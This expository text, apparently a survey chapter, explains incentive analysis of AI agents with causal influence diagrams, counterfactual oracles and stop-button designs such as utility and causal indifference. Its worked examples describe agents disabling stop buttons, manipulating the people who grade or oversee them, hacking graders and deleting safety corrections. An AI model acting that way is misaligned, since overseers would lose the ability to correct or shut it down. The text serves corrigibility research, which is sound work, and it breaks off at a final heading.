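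The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision cannot affect X, X already has the value it would have under d, so forcing it to that value changes nothing. If X cannot affect any utility node, forcing it to a different value changes no utility. Either way, the two expected utilities are equal. The test is complete because, when such a path exists, each variable along it can be defined to copy the one before, so that action 1 gives a utility of 1 and action 0 gives a utility of 0. The agent then chooses 1, and replacing X with the value it would have had under 0 reduces the utility to 0.

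Applied to the grade predictor, the four tests give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| High school | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| Education | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Grade | Possible | No | Possible | No |

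The grade can have value of control, because the predictor would do better if it could arrange for every student to get the same grade. But its predictions affect only its accuracy, so no variable in the table can have an instrumental control incentive. If teachers saw the predictions and gave less help to students with low ones, the diagram would need an arrow from the predicted grade to education. Education and grade could then both have an instrumental control incentive, because the predictor might make its predictions come true.

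A related concept is intent. Carey builds on earlier definitions, under which an agent intends to influence X if another action would have done at least as well had the chosen action's effect on X been guaranteed. In the stop-button example, leaving the button alone would be worth 10 if nobody was going to press it, while disabling it is worth only 9, so the agent intends to influence the button by disabling it. Carey proved that intent has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. However, intent concerns a model of what the agent believes, which may differ from a model of its actual situation.

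### Clicks and opinions

The second main example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. In the diagram, the user's original opinions and the posts both influence the user's later opinions. The posts and the later opinions both influence the clicks. The path

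posts → influenced opinions → clicks

means that the influenced opinions can have an instrumental control incentive. The original opinions cannot, because the posts come too late to affect them.

Suppose that every user starts out moderate, that balanced posts keep them moderate, and that polarising posts polarise them. The invented numbers below show how many clicks a batch of posts gets from each kind of user.

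| Posts | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from a polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 20 |
| Polarising | 30 | 60 |

The system shows polarising posts because they get 60 clicks, while balanced posts get 40. Polarising posts get that many because they polarise the user. The nested counterfactual keeps the polarising posts but gives the user the opinions they would have had after balanced posts. Those opinions are moderate, and a moderate user clicks on polarising posts 30 times. So 30 of the system's 60 clicks come from its influence on opinions, and without that influence it would have done better to show balanced posts, which get 40.

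Designers cannot easily stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change what the system is rewarded for. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding it for predicted clicks, calculated from a model of the user's original opinions. The influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so the system cannot have an instrumental control incentive on them. In the example, balanced posts now earn 40 and polarising posts 30, so the system shows balanced ones. The predicted clicks still lie between the decision and the utility, so the system has reason to choose posts that the user would like. This is an example of an objective that leaves out a single causal path.

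The fix depends on a predictor that doesn't include the effect of changed opinions. If engineers train it on records of users who have already seen many polarising posts, it may learn that polarising posts get 60 clicks, which would restore the old incentive. One precaution is to train it on data in which each user has seen only one post.

Carey describes a variant that rewards the clicks a user would have given after seeing posts that change nobody's opinions. Designers cannot observe that number directly because the user has seen other posts, so they can estimate it only by making further assumptions about how opinions change.

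### What a path does not establish

The absence of a path rules an incentive out, whatever the numbers. The presence of a path only allows it. The stop-button diagram stays the same whatever the chance p that the operators press a working button, but the agent's situation does not:

- If p = 0, the button stays unpressed whatever the agent does, and there is no incentive to control it.
- If p = 1/20, leaving the button alone is the best action, with an expected utility of 9.5. Yet the button has an instrumental control incentive by the formal definition, because the agent would get 10 if the button behaved as though disabled.
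- If p = 1/2, the agent disables the button.

In the middle case, disabling the button would gain the agent 0.5 on average but lose it 1 in output. So an agent will not necessarily interfere with a variable it has an incentive to control. That depends on the size of the gain compared with the loss, and the diagram contains neither. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. He suggests that a proof might resemble an existing one for d-separation, which shows that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models.

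Instrumental control incentives also don't cover side effects. If we change one number in the clicks example, so that moderate users click on polarising posts 45 times, the system prefers polarising posts under the redesigned objective, by 45 to 40. It then polarises its users even though it gains nothing from the change in their opinions.

To describe such cases, Carey added the impact incentive, the main new concept in the extended version of *Agent Incentives*. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than a set distance from where some baseline policy would leave it. Under the graphical test, any variable downstream of the decision can have an impact incentive, as long as some utility node is also downstream of the decision. Most realistic diagrams have many such variables, so the test rules out little.

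A designer can limit side effects by penalising the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive where there was none. The agent now gets more utility when the variable stays near its baseline, so it has reason to control that variable, including by counteracting changes other people make. He thinks this suits a recommender that should actively protect users from extremist content, but not one that should leave them free to develop new interests.

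All of these conclusions depend on the diagram being right. If the diagram omitted the arrow from A to B, for example, the test would wrongly rule out an instrumental control incentive on the stop button. Data alone may not reveal such a mistake, because diagrams with different causal arrows can fit the same statistics. Everitt and colleagues argue that one cannot infer most types of incentive without a causal model. Carey sees the tests as most useful when experts know which variables influence which, but not by how much. He suggests that where there is plenty of experimental data, one might measure properties such as counterfactual fairness directly.

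The incentives in a diagram also depend on what the modeller calls the agent, as they did for the actor-critic design. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a system trained by Q-learning. The system estimates the reward of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller draws the whole system as one agent that maximises reward, the next state can have an instrumental control incentive, but if she draws only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the next state becomes a side effect, even though the system has the same influence on it.

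### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one of them can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens with the code 9-9. If the agent enters 9 first, it gains by controlling the second digit. If it enters 8 first, the lock stays shut whatever it does next, so the second digit has no instrumental control incentive.

He therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive: present under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, under all policies, and under at least one policy. The second digit has an incentive under all optimal policies but not under all policies. To rule out all four versions at a particular decision, a modeller can turn the other decisions into chance nodes and apply the single-decision test. This works for response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives.

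For value of information, van Merwijk and colleagues proved a stronger result. In a diagram with several decisions, removing one nonrequisite information arrow can make another nonrequisite, so the modeller keeps removing them until none is left. The order of removal doesn't affect the final diagram. If the original diagram is soluble, an observed chance node can have value of information for a decision exactly when its information arrow survives. Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown that the removed arrows carry no value, so the new part was the proof that a chance node can have value of information whenever its arrow survives.

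The guessing game from the single-decision proof is not enough here. Suppose the agent observes a coin toss X at both an earlier decision D and a later decision D′, and earns 1 if its choice at D′ matches X. It does not need to observe X at D, since observing it at D′ is enough. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding two hidden random bits. At D, the agent chooses which of the bits it will see at D′, where it must name one of them and state its value. It earns 1 if the stated value is correct and another 1 if it named the bit that X picks out. To be sure of both, the agent has to reveal the right bit at D, and for that it must observe X at D. For larger diagrams, the proof links many such games in a tree.

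The theorem covers chance nodes but not an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. If D and D′ both affect the utility and the agent observes D when choosing D′, the removals leave the arrow from D to D′ in place. But the agent can fix a best action for D in advance, so observing D doesn't help it choose D′.

Carey proved that in diagrams that are not soluble, such as the pig breeder's, many observations that the existing test cannot rule out have value in some model. He left a complete test for all such diagrams as an open problem.

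The single-decision tests can give wrong results when there are several agents, because the other agents may adapt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who becomes more cautious on learning that an agent has better information. The extra information can then lower the agent's expected utility, which cannot happen to a single agent that is free to ignore what it sees. They consider the tests safe to use when nothing else in the system adapts to the change being tested.

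## Building a counterfactual diagram for the agent to plan in

A diagram may show that an agent has reason to control something it should leave alone, and the designers may be unable to remove that causal path from the real world. For example, posts will influence opinions however the diagram is drawn. But designers can choose the diagram the agent uses to work out its best action, and that diagram does not have to be accurate. Holtman calls this approach counterfactual planning.

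### Two diagrams and an agent definition

Holtman specifies a learning agent with two diagrams and a formula that joins them. One diagram, the learning world, represents the world in which the agent acts. It has states S_t and actions A_t, as in an MDP, plus a node O_t for the agent's record of observations. At each step the record gains an entry containing the previous state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. The record may start empty or contain entries from earlier training, for instance in a simulator. Arrows run from both S_t and O_t to A_t, so the agent's action can depend on its whole record as well as the current state, and the policy has the form π(o, s).

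The agent does not know the true transition probabilities T, so its learning system, 𝓛, estimates them from the record o. The estimate is the prediction function L = 𝓛(o), which gives the probability of each possible next state for any state and action. Learning is perfect if L eventually equals T, which generally happens only in toy worlds. Learning is reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to T for the application, for example by reaching a minimum score on a benchmark test.

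The planning world is a causal influence diagram that the agent's computing core builds from these parts. It starts from the current state s, uses L to get from each state to the next, and has utility nodes that apply a reward function R. Like any such diagram it has an optimal policy, π*_p. The agent definition then specifies how the core must choose real actions:

π(o, s) = π*_p(s), where L = 𝓛(o).

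The agent takes the action that the best planning-world policy specifies for the current state. The core builds a new planning world at every step from the latest record and state, so the agent carries out only the first action of each plan. Holtman calls this the factual planning agent because its planning world projects the future as accurately as the learning system allows. In practice, it would also take an occasional random action so that its record eventually covers the whole environment.

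A counterfactual planner can have the same learning world and the same learning system. Its planning world is inaccurate on purpose.

### Planning only N steps ahead

The simplest change is to end the planning world after N steps, although the agent will go on acting in the learning world indefinitely. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day, but could instead spend three days building a machine, making none during that time, and then make 50 a day. A factual planner with a long horizon builds the machine. If N = 3, building the machine yields no paperclips before the planning world ends, while ordinary production yields 30, so the agent doesn't build it. Each day its new planning world again ends three days ahead, so it never builds the machine. If N = 4, it would, because building the machine yields 50 paperclips within the four days and ordinary production yields 40.

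Holtman sees three advantages in this short-sightedness. Overseers don't have to look for schemes that pay off only after N steps. Mistakes in how the reward function values the far future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to look ahead. However, the agent also neglects useful work with delayed benefits, such as maintenance that prevents a breakdown next month. A short horizon also doesn't prevent harmful actions that bring reward soon. An agent that expects its operators to press the stop button tomorrow can have reason to disable the button today, even if N is small.

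### Indifference and how to design for it

Designers usually want an agent to disregard one variable, however soon it matters. Holtman calls this indifference and defines it by a comparison between two diagrams. Take a planning world p and a node X in it. Make a copy, q, in which some arbitrary rule D sets X instead of X's usual function. The agent is indifferent to X if and only if its expected utility is the same in both diagrams for every possible D:

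𝒰_p = 𝒰_q for all D.

Indifference is a stronger condition than the absence of an instrumental control incentive. The holidaymaker has no such incentive over the weather, but she is not indifferent to it.

For variables downstream of a decision, the graphical test for indifference is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive. If no directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node, the agent is indifferent to X. Since X is downstream of the decision, the lack of such a path means that no path leads from X to a utility node, so changing the rule that sets X does not affect utility. The test does not apply to the weather in the holiday example, because the weather is not downstream of the decision.

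Holtman turns the test into a four-step procedure for making an agent indifferent to X:

1. Add an observation record to the learning world, if it lacks one.
2. Draw a planning world that projects the agent's environment, with decision nodes in place of the policy nodes and with utility nodes for the reward function R.
3. Find every path to a utility node that runs through X, and break it by deleting or rerouting arrows. It is also permissible to delete whole nodes, or to add new ones for the rerouted arrows to start from.
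4. Write the agent definition that joins the two diagrams.

Step 3 can always be done by deleting every utility node, but that makes the agent indifferent to everything and R irrelevant to what it does. It is harder to break the paths through X and still get useful behaviour. Holtman applies the method to an agent whose reward function people can update through an input terminal. He also builds an agent with a stop button by leaving the button's effect out of the planning world.

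### Rerouting, fixing and copying

Designers can carry out step 3 in different ways, and their choice can change the agent's behaviour. In the earlier clicks example, balanced posts get 40 clicks from a moderate user and 20 from a polarised one, while polarising posts get 30 and 60. Suppose that every user starts the week moderate, and that the week's news polarises half of those who see balanced posts. Polarising posts still polarise everyone. In an accurate planning world, balanced posts average 30 clicks per user and polarising posts average 60.

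One way to make the system indifferent to the user's later opinions is to reroute an arrow so that clicks depend on the user's original opinions instead, as in the predicted-clicks objective. Another is to intervene on the later opinions, fixing them at some value such as "moderate".

The remaining method copies part of the diagram. A twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994, has an actual half and a hypothetical half that share the same random background factors. The actual half contains the agent's real action, and the hypothetical half replaces it with another that the designers specify. Here, the user in the hypothetical half always sees balanced posts. The clicks depend on the posts in the actual half and the user's opinions in the hypothetical half.

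| Planning world | Opinions that determine the clicks | Balanced posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Those that the posts and the news produce | 30 | 60 |
| Rerouted | The original ones | 40 | 30 |
| Fixed | Moderate, whatever happens | 40 | 30 |
| Twin network | Those the user would have after balanced posts | 30 | 45 |

In all three altered worlds, the system gains nothing by changing anyone's opinions. With the twin network, it still chooses polarising posts because they appeal to the half of its users whom the news would have polarised anyway, and it polarises the other half as a side effect. Fixing the opinions at "polarised" would lead to the same choice, because polarising posts would get 60 clicks and the alternative would get 20.

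The methods also differ in what the agent has to know. For rerouting, it needs the variable's value when it plans, but doesn't have to predict how that value will change. Holtman points out that designers can then leave the variable's later values out of the planning world, and its history out of the record. For fixing, the agent doesn't need the current value, because the designers supply one. With either method, the agent has to predict clicks for combinations of posts and opinions that its record may rarely contain, such as a user who stays moderate through weeks of polarising posts.

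A twin network requires a prediction of what would have happened under an action the agent may not take. If only averages matter, an experiment can supply this prediction. For example, showing balanced posts to randomly chosen users might reveal that half of them become polarised. The designers need a full structural causal model to predict what a particular user would have thought after seeing balanced posts, given how she behaved after seeing polarising ones. *Woulda Coulda Shoulda Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search* (2019) uses such models to predict how logged episodes would have gone under different actions. The designers have to assume part of the model because, as Dawid objects, data can't fully test counterfactual claims.

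Designers can make these changes without understanding how L represents the world internally, because they edit only the arrows and nodes around it. However, the unwanted variable must have its own node. This is easy to arrange for a digital signal that arrives at a known input, but harder for opinions. If opinions are also represented in a general node for the user's state, the edit leaves a path through that node.

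Holtman also considers editing the planning world's starting state. This requires a model that designers can read, such as a list of the physical objects around the agent. Designers could then give the people in the planning world powerful weapons that the real people lack, to make the agent less willing to start a fight.

### A predictor that answers as if nobody will read the answer

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can be unsafe even though it takes no other actions, because people act on its answers. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system receives full reward for accuracy. In the diagram, a direct arrow connects the answer to the reward, and an indirect path connects them through the state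 of the world. Designers want to remove the indirect path but keep the direct arrow, because without it the oracle would have no reason to be accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated a milder case with 26 fictional companies. Each company makes a fixed profit if nobody sees the oracle's prediction, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction if the prediction is public. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for matching the published outcome would do best to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be correct, but publishing it would have raised the profit by 75%.

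A counterfactual oracle predicts a profit of 6, the profit if nobody reads the answer. Everitt and colleagues draw the oracle's situation as a twin network. One half shows the actual world, where people read the answer and react to it. The other half shows a hypothetical world where nobody reads it, and the reward depends on how well the answer matches what happens there. The diagram has no arrow from the actual state of the world to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing that state.

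### Random erasures

A real reward requires a real outcome to compare the answer with, and Armstrong and O'Rourke get one by sometimes hiding the answer. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its highest goal is to be released, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to erase the answer. Usually the answer is kept, and the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally the answer is erased, so nobody ever sees it, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

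Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and E an erasure, and let I_E be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

R = −I_E (F − o)².

The expected reward is −P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²], where Var stands for variance. The oracle cannot affect the variance or the probability of an erasure, so its best answer is o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A message that persuades people to release the oracle cannot increase the reward, because people only read it when the reward is already fixed at 0.

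*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* draws the scheme as two diagrams. In "read mode", the oracle's answer can affect the world but the reward is always 0. In "reward mode", the oracle is rewarded for accuracy but its answer cannot affect the world. The oracle has to give one answer without knowing which mode it is in.

In the company simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network only on the erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error about the profits of companies whose predictions were public could not, because a perfect counterfactual prediction of a profit c leads to an actual profit of 1.3c. This gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. Users of such an oracle have to remember that its answers describe what would happen if they never saw them. This is an advantage for warnings,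 because people predict disasters in order to prevent them.

The scheme constrains what people can ask and how they behave after an erasure. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must test it even when they have not seen the oracle's answer, or the automated system has nothing to measure. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer, and that answer could be self-fulfilling.

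Erasures also make training data scarce. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, people have to ask 100,000 questions, and go without an answer to 1,000 of them, to give the oracle 1,000 training examples. Feedback on a question about the next five years takes five years to arrive.

In return, they get training data that matches the questions they care about. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that an erasure just selects an episode for training. Because the selection is random and comes after the answer, the erased questions are a fair sample of all the questions people ask. Dai takes this argument from Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which contrasts this approach with the usual practice of collecting data, training a system and then deploying it. Under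 that practice, the data go out of date, and the system may learn patterns that hold only in the training set.

Training an oracle on data from before it existed has another weakness, because the data come from a world in which nobody read its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that several policies can fit such data equally well. Once people start to read the answers, some of these policies would predict the real world and others a counterfactual one.

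### A blank screen in the planning world

Holtman moves the erasures from the real world to the planning world. His oracle displays its answers on a computer screen. People always see these answers in the learning world, but in the planning world they always see a blank screen. The answer has an arrow to the utility node, which scores it as a prediction of the planning world's state two steps later. The answer has no arrow to that state itself. This intervention fixes what people see but leaves the oracle free to choose its answer.

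People always get an answer, but the learning system now has to predict how the world develops after a blank screen, and its record contains none. Holtman suggests two remedies. One is to bring back some random erasures in the learning world as a special kind of exploration. The other is to use the times when people asked about something else. For example, an answer about the wheat harvest reveals nothing about a company's profit, so the profit that follows is a fair guide to what it would have been after a blank screen. This works less well if people ask about the company every day, or if an answer about wheat affects the company's profit in some other way.

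### Whether the incentive to manipulate is gone

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated system that grades it. In a comment on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that this is a very large assumption. The grader is a physical machine, so it is not causally independent of the oracle's output. He argued that making the grader very hard to hack runs into the same problems as locking up a dangerous AI, since the system inside is still looking for ways to do harm. In the diagram, the arrow from answer to reward represents a real process, which an answer might corrupt to earn a high reward.

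Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the machine only stores its answer in memory and measures the distance from an independently recorded outcome. Christiano added that the usual training method, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, does not select for hacking the grader. He thought the main question was what goal the trained network ends up with. Dai came to agree, but then found the question harder than expected. A network that tries to be accurate and one that tries to get a good grade behave identically in training as long as neither hacks anything. Even the network that tries to be accurate might try to change the outcome to fit its answer. Designers want a network that acts as though it had no influence on the outcome, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

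Dai imagines an oracle that foresees a hostile government or another AI taking over its reward signal. Such an oracle would give whatever answer the future controller will reward, and in most episodes people would read that answer. An oracle that cares about its rewards in later episodes is also dangerous, because it could gain by using today's answer to influence them. Christiano responded that most training algorithms in use roughly optimise the reward within each episode, though another commenter thought that agents with longer-term goals might emerge anyway if they are simpler.

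Turner's objection does not apply to Holtman's oracle as specified. The oracle's score is a calculation inside the planning world, where the answer affects only the score, so the oracle has no grader to corrupt. The objection does apply if engineers produce the oracle by training a network on graded answers instead of building the planner that the diagrams describe.

Removing the incentive also does not stop the prediction from affecting the outcome. The prediction of 6 still raises the profit to 7.8, although the oracle gains nothing from the increase. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what an answer can do by restricting the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. But people always read the answer, so this oracle still has an incentive to prefer self-fulfilling answers.

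### Whether the agent will correct the false world

An obvious objection to all these designs is that an intelligent agent will notice that its planning world is false and correct it. This assumes that the agent will have a motive to correct the planning world as well as the knowledge that it is false.

More evidence will not correct the falsehood in an agent's planning world. The oracle's record, for example, is full of people reading its answers, but the learning system's only task in Holtman's design is to make L approximate T, and the falsehood is not in L. The short-horizon agent's L can be perfect, because its planning world is false only in that it stops after N steps. Designers decide where it stops, and no observation can change their decision. Similarly, a route planner set to avoid motorways will not use one, however much data it has about them.

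Holtman accepts that an agent might learn about itself. Each entry in the record shows what the agent did in some state, so a second learning system could use the record to estimate the agent's policy. This might give the agent an accurate description of its odd behaviour. None of his agent definitions uses such an estimate to build the planning world, so having it would not change what the agent does.

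The claim about motive is that the agent wants to maximise R, that the false planning world costs it R, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent will therefore find a reason to remove the falsehood. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function R, and it loses nothing. For the paperclip maker with N = 3, the world ends in three days, and building the machine really would be a mistake. The agent in the learning world just carries out the policy π. Anyone who insists on giving it a reward function can use this one:

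R^π(o, s, a) = 1 if a = π(o, s), and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives 1 for each action its specification requires and 0 for any other, so it maximises R^π by doing what it already does. The same construction works for any behaviour.

This refutes the claim that rationality alone would force the agent to pursue R in the real world, but it does not show that the agent is safe. An agent that disables every stop button it finds also maximises some reward function, namely one that rewards disabling stop buttons. R^π also does not show whether the machine that engineers build will follow π. Holtman's case for safety rests on the separation between learning and planning, and R^π only helps rebut a bad argument against that case.

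That separation exists when engineers write the planner as a separate program and use machine learning only to supply L. Even then, the argument removes only one motive for interfering with the hardware. Holtman notes that an agent whose reward depends on sensor readings may have an incentive to alter its computing core to raise those readings. Large errors in L could also lead the agent to damage the core by accident.

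The objection has much more force if a single network learns to predict and to act at the same time. Holtman observes that researchers usually judge an agent by how close it comes to the maximum possible reward. By that standard, the agent that never builds the machine is defective, and training that rewards real paperclips would tend to correct this. Engineers could in theory train the network on R^π instead, but he warns that this might take impractically long. It also wouldn't determine what the network represents internally. Richens (2025), in *General agents need world models*, argues that an agent able to pursue a wide range of goals must have a model of its world. In a trained network, nobody drew that model, so designers who want to reroute one of its arrows would first have to find it.

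## Giving the agent a stop button it has no reason to resist

In the stop-button example, a plain utility maximiser disables the button because disabling it is worth 9, while the alternatives are worth 5 and 6.5. Three proposed designs remove this incentive. If people stop the agent, utility indifference gives it the utility it would have expected had it kept running. Causal indifference makes the agent choose as if a coin toss decided whether the stop signal arrives. Holtman's design leaves the button's effect out of the model the agent plans with. Under all three designs the agent leaves the button working, but only causal indifference gives it a reason to prepare for a shutdown.

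Soares and colleagues want an agent with a stop button to accept shutdown, and any agents it builds to accept shutdown too. They also require that the agent has no incentive to get the button pressed, and that it otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Utility indifference and causal indifference both combine a normal utility function, U_N, with a shutdown utility function, U_S. In the example, U_N is the value of the output if the agent keeps running. It is 10 if the agent left the button alone and 9 if it disabled the button or prepared for shutdown. U_S is the value of what remains if the operators stop the agent. It is 4 if the agent prepared and 0 if it didn't.

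### Paying the agent for being stopped

Suppose the designers give the agent a fixed utility c whenever people stop it. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + c/2, which beats disabling it only if c is above 8. If the agent could press the button itself without losing any utility, it would do so whenever c was above 10. Setting c to 9 works, but only as long as the output keeps its value. If that value doubles, disabling the button is worth 18 and leaving it alone is worth 14.5, so the agent disables it. Setting c too high is also dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

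The compensating utility therefore has to depend on the agent's own expectations. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) shows how to do this for an AI whose guard can blow it up with a detonator. An ordinary AI that planned to misbehave would first have to take control of the detonator or the guard. If the AI valued being blown up as highly as getting away with it, seizing the detonator would only add a step that could go wrong. Armstrong groups possible worlds that have the same history up to the point where the explosion could happen. In the worlds where it does happen, he adds to the AI's utility the average utility without the explosion minus the average utility with it. The chance of an explosion then has no effect on what the AI does beforehand. Designers can make this correction without understanding the original utility function, however complicated it is.

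The version that Soares and colleagues analyse has the same structure. If a is the agent's action before any press, its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if it had kept running. The second subtracts the utility it expects from being stopped. The agent can't change f after the button is pressed, so from then on it does best by maximising U_S, which means shutting down.

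If the agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 0 = 10, and the agent gets 10 whether or not the operators stop it. If it prepares, f is 9 − 4 = 5, and the agent gets 9 either way. Disabling the button is also worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. More generally, Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. Until the button could be pressed, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it.

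The formula gives no value of f when the button is disabled, because f refers to what happens after a press. This is harmless in the example, where the correction is never applied. But Armstrong warns that software computing the correction might have to divide zero by zero. He recommends making shutdown depend on something like a quantum measurement, so that the probability of shutdown stays fixed and above zero.

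Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend compensation to any planned switch from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch, the agent receives a corrective reward

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could have expected from then on under R, and V(R′) is what it now expects under R′. Before the switch, the agent acts as if R would last forever. After it, the agent maximises R′.

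One example is a robot at a concert that is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. While giving out wristbands, it loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human spot check, which covers 1% of people, finds that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar, it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. Half the people are adults, and the robot can judge this correctly by sight two times in three. It can expect about 0.50 per person if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. Adding a corrective reward, C, between the two jobs removes the gain from extra wristbands, because C cancels whatever the robot expects to earn at the bar. The robot then gives wristbands only to people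 who look old enough.

An agent that can modify itself might remove the correction C. Armstrong thought in 2010 that an AI would normally keep it when improving itself, although he advised great care. The later paper found that deleting C would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than all of V(R′), which gives the agent a small reason to keep C.

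In the stop-button example, cancelling 99% of U_S raises the score for preparing from 9 to 9.02, still below the 10 for leaving the button alone. Preparing becomes the best action only if the formula cancels less than half of U_S. But the prepared agent would then get 9 if it kept running and more than 11 if the operators stopped it, so it would have reason to get itself stopped.

### Conditional and counterfactual compensation

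The formula for f conditions on nobody having pressed the button, and that fact can be evidence about other things. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that values a coin toss at 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or build an arm that presses the stop button if the coin lands tails.

Watching scores 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The agent gets that amount whether or not the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the arm then presses the button and the agent receives the compensation.

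The same reasoning is more dangerous when people take the place of the arm. If the operators are likely to stop the agent after an event it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change them so that they won't stop it. If the agent cannot reach its own button, it may commit itself to acting destructively after every disappointing outcome so that people will press the button for it.

Counterfactual compensation replaces the condition with an intervention, so that the agent receives

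E[U_N | do(not pressed); a].

Setting the button from outside gives no information about the coin, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem but left the details to later work. In the stop-button example, both kinds of compensation give the same scores, because only the agent's action influences both the button and the output.

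### Letting an imaginary coin decide

Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a design that uses interventions for both outcomes and pays no compensation. It scores each action by

q E[U_N | do(not pressed); a] + (1 − q) E[U_S | do(pressed); a],

where the designers choose the weight q. With q = 1/2, the agent plans as if a fair coin decided whether the stop signal arrived:

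- Leaving the button alone scores 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5.
- Disabling it scores 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 0 = 4.5. The imaginary coin can send the signal even if the agent has disabled the button, and the agent has saved no work.
- Preparing scores 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 4 = 6.5.

The agent prepares for the possibility that the stop signal will come. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls this design causal indifference and represents it with the same diagram as utility indifference, in which the agent's action has no influence on the signal. A utility-indifferent agent plans as if the signal would certainly not come, while a causally indifferent agent gives some weight to both cases.

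The choice of q determines how much the agent will sacrifice for a clean shutdown. In the example, leaving the button alone scores 10q, disabling it scores 9q and preparing scores 4 + 5q. Disabling is never the best action, because it reduces output by one unit and cannot change the signal. Preparing is best if q is below 0.8. If q is above 0.8, the agent leaves the button alone, as a utility-indifferent agent does.

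A badly chosen q makes the agent waste effort. Suppose the operators press the button only once in a hundred runs, but q is still 1/2. The agent prepares for the press every time, and its true average is 8.95. Without preparing, it would have averaged 9.9.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, removes the need to choose the weight by hand. It uses two copies of the agent's action, one that determines the chance of a press and one that determines everything else. A choice is acceptable only if it scores highest when the chance of a press is fixed at the value that choice produces. In the stop-button example, disabling the button fails this test because it makes the chance of a press zero, and at that chance disabling scores 9 while leaving the button alone scores 10. Preparing passes because it leaves the chance at 1/2,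 where it scores highest.

Sometimes only a random choice passes. In the same post, an agent has ten turns to make paperclips, and people press its button once it has made eight. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of turns it spends shut down if somebody does. A commenter calculated that the agent should shut itself down immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise make paperclips until people stop it. The agent never attacks the button, but its true expected utility is only 10/9.

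Engineers can approximate the imaginary coin with a rare real event, much as random erasures do for an oracle. In Taylor's scheme, a hidden mechanism very occasionally holds the button up or pushes it down, and only those occasions count towards the agent's utility. On those occasions, pushing or guarding the button has no effect. The agent can see the button's position but not whether the mechanism caused it. However, until the agent sees the button's final position, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions, because it doesn't yet know which goal it will have.

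The spot checks at the concert can serve as the rare event. Armstrong and O'Rourke count the robot's drink rewards only for people whose age a human has checked. The robot gains 1 for serving a checked adult and loses 1 for serving a checked minor. A human corrects any mistaken wristband during the check, so the robot cannot raise its reward by handing out extra wristbands.

### Planning as if the button did nothing

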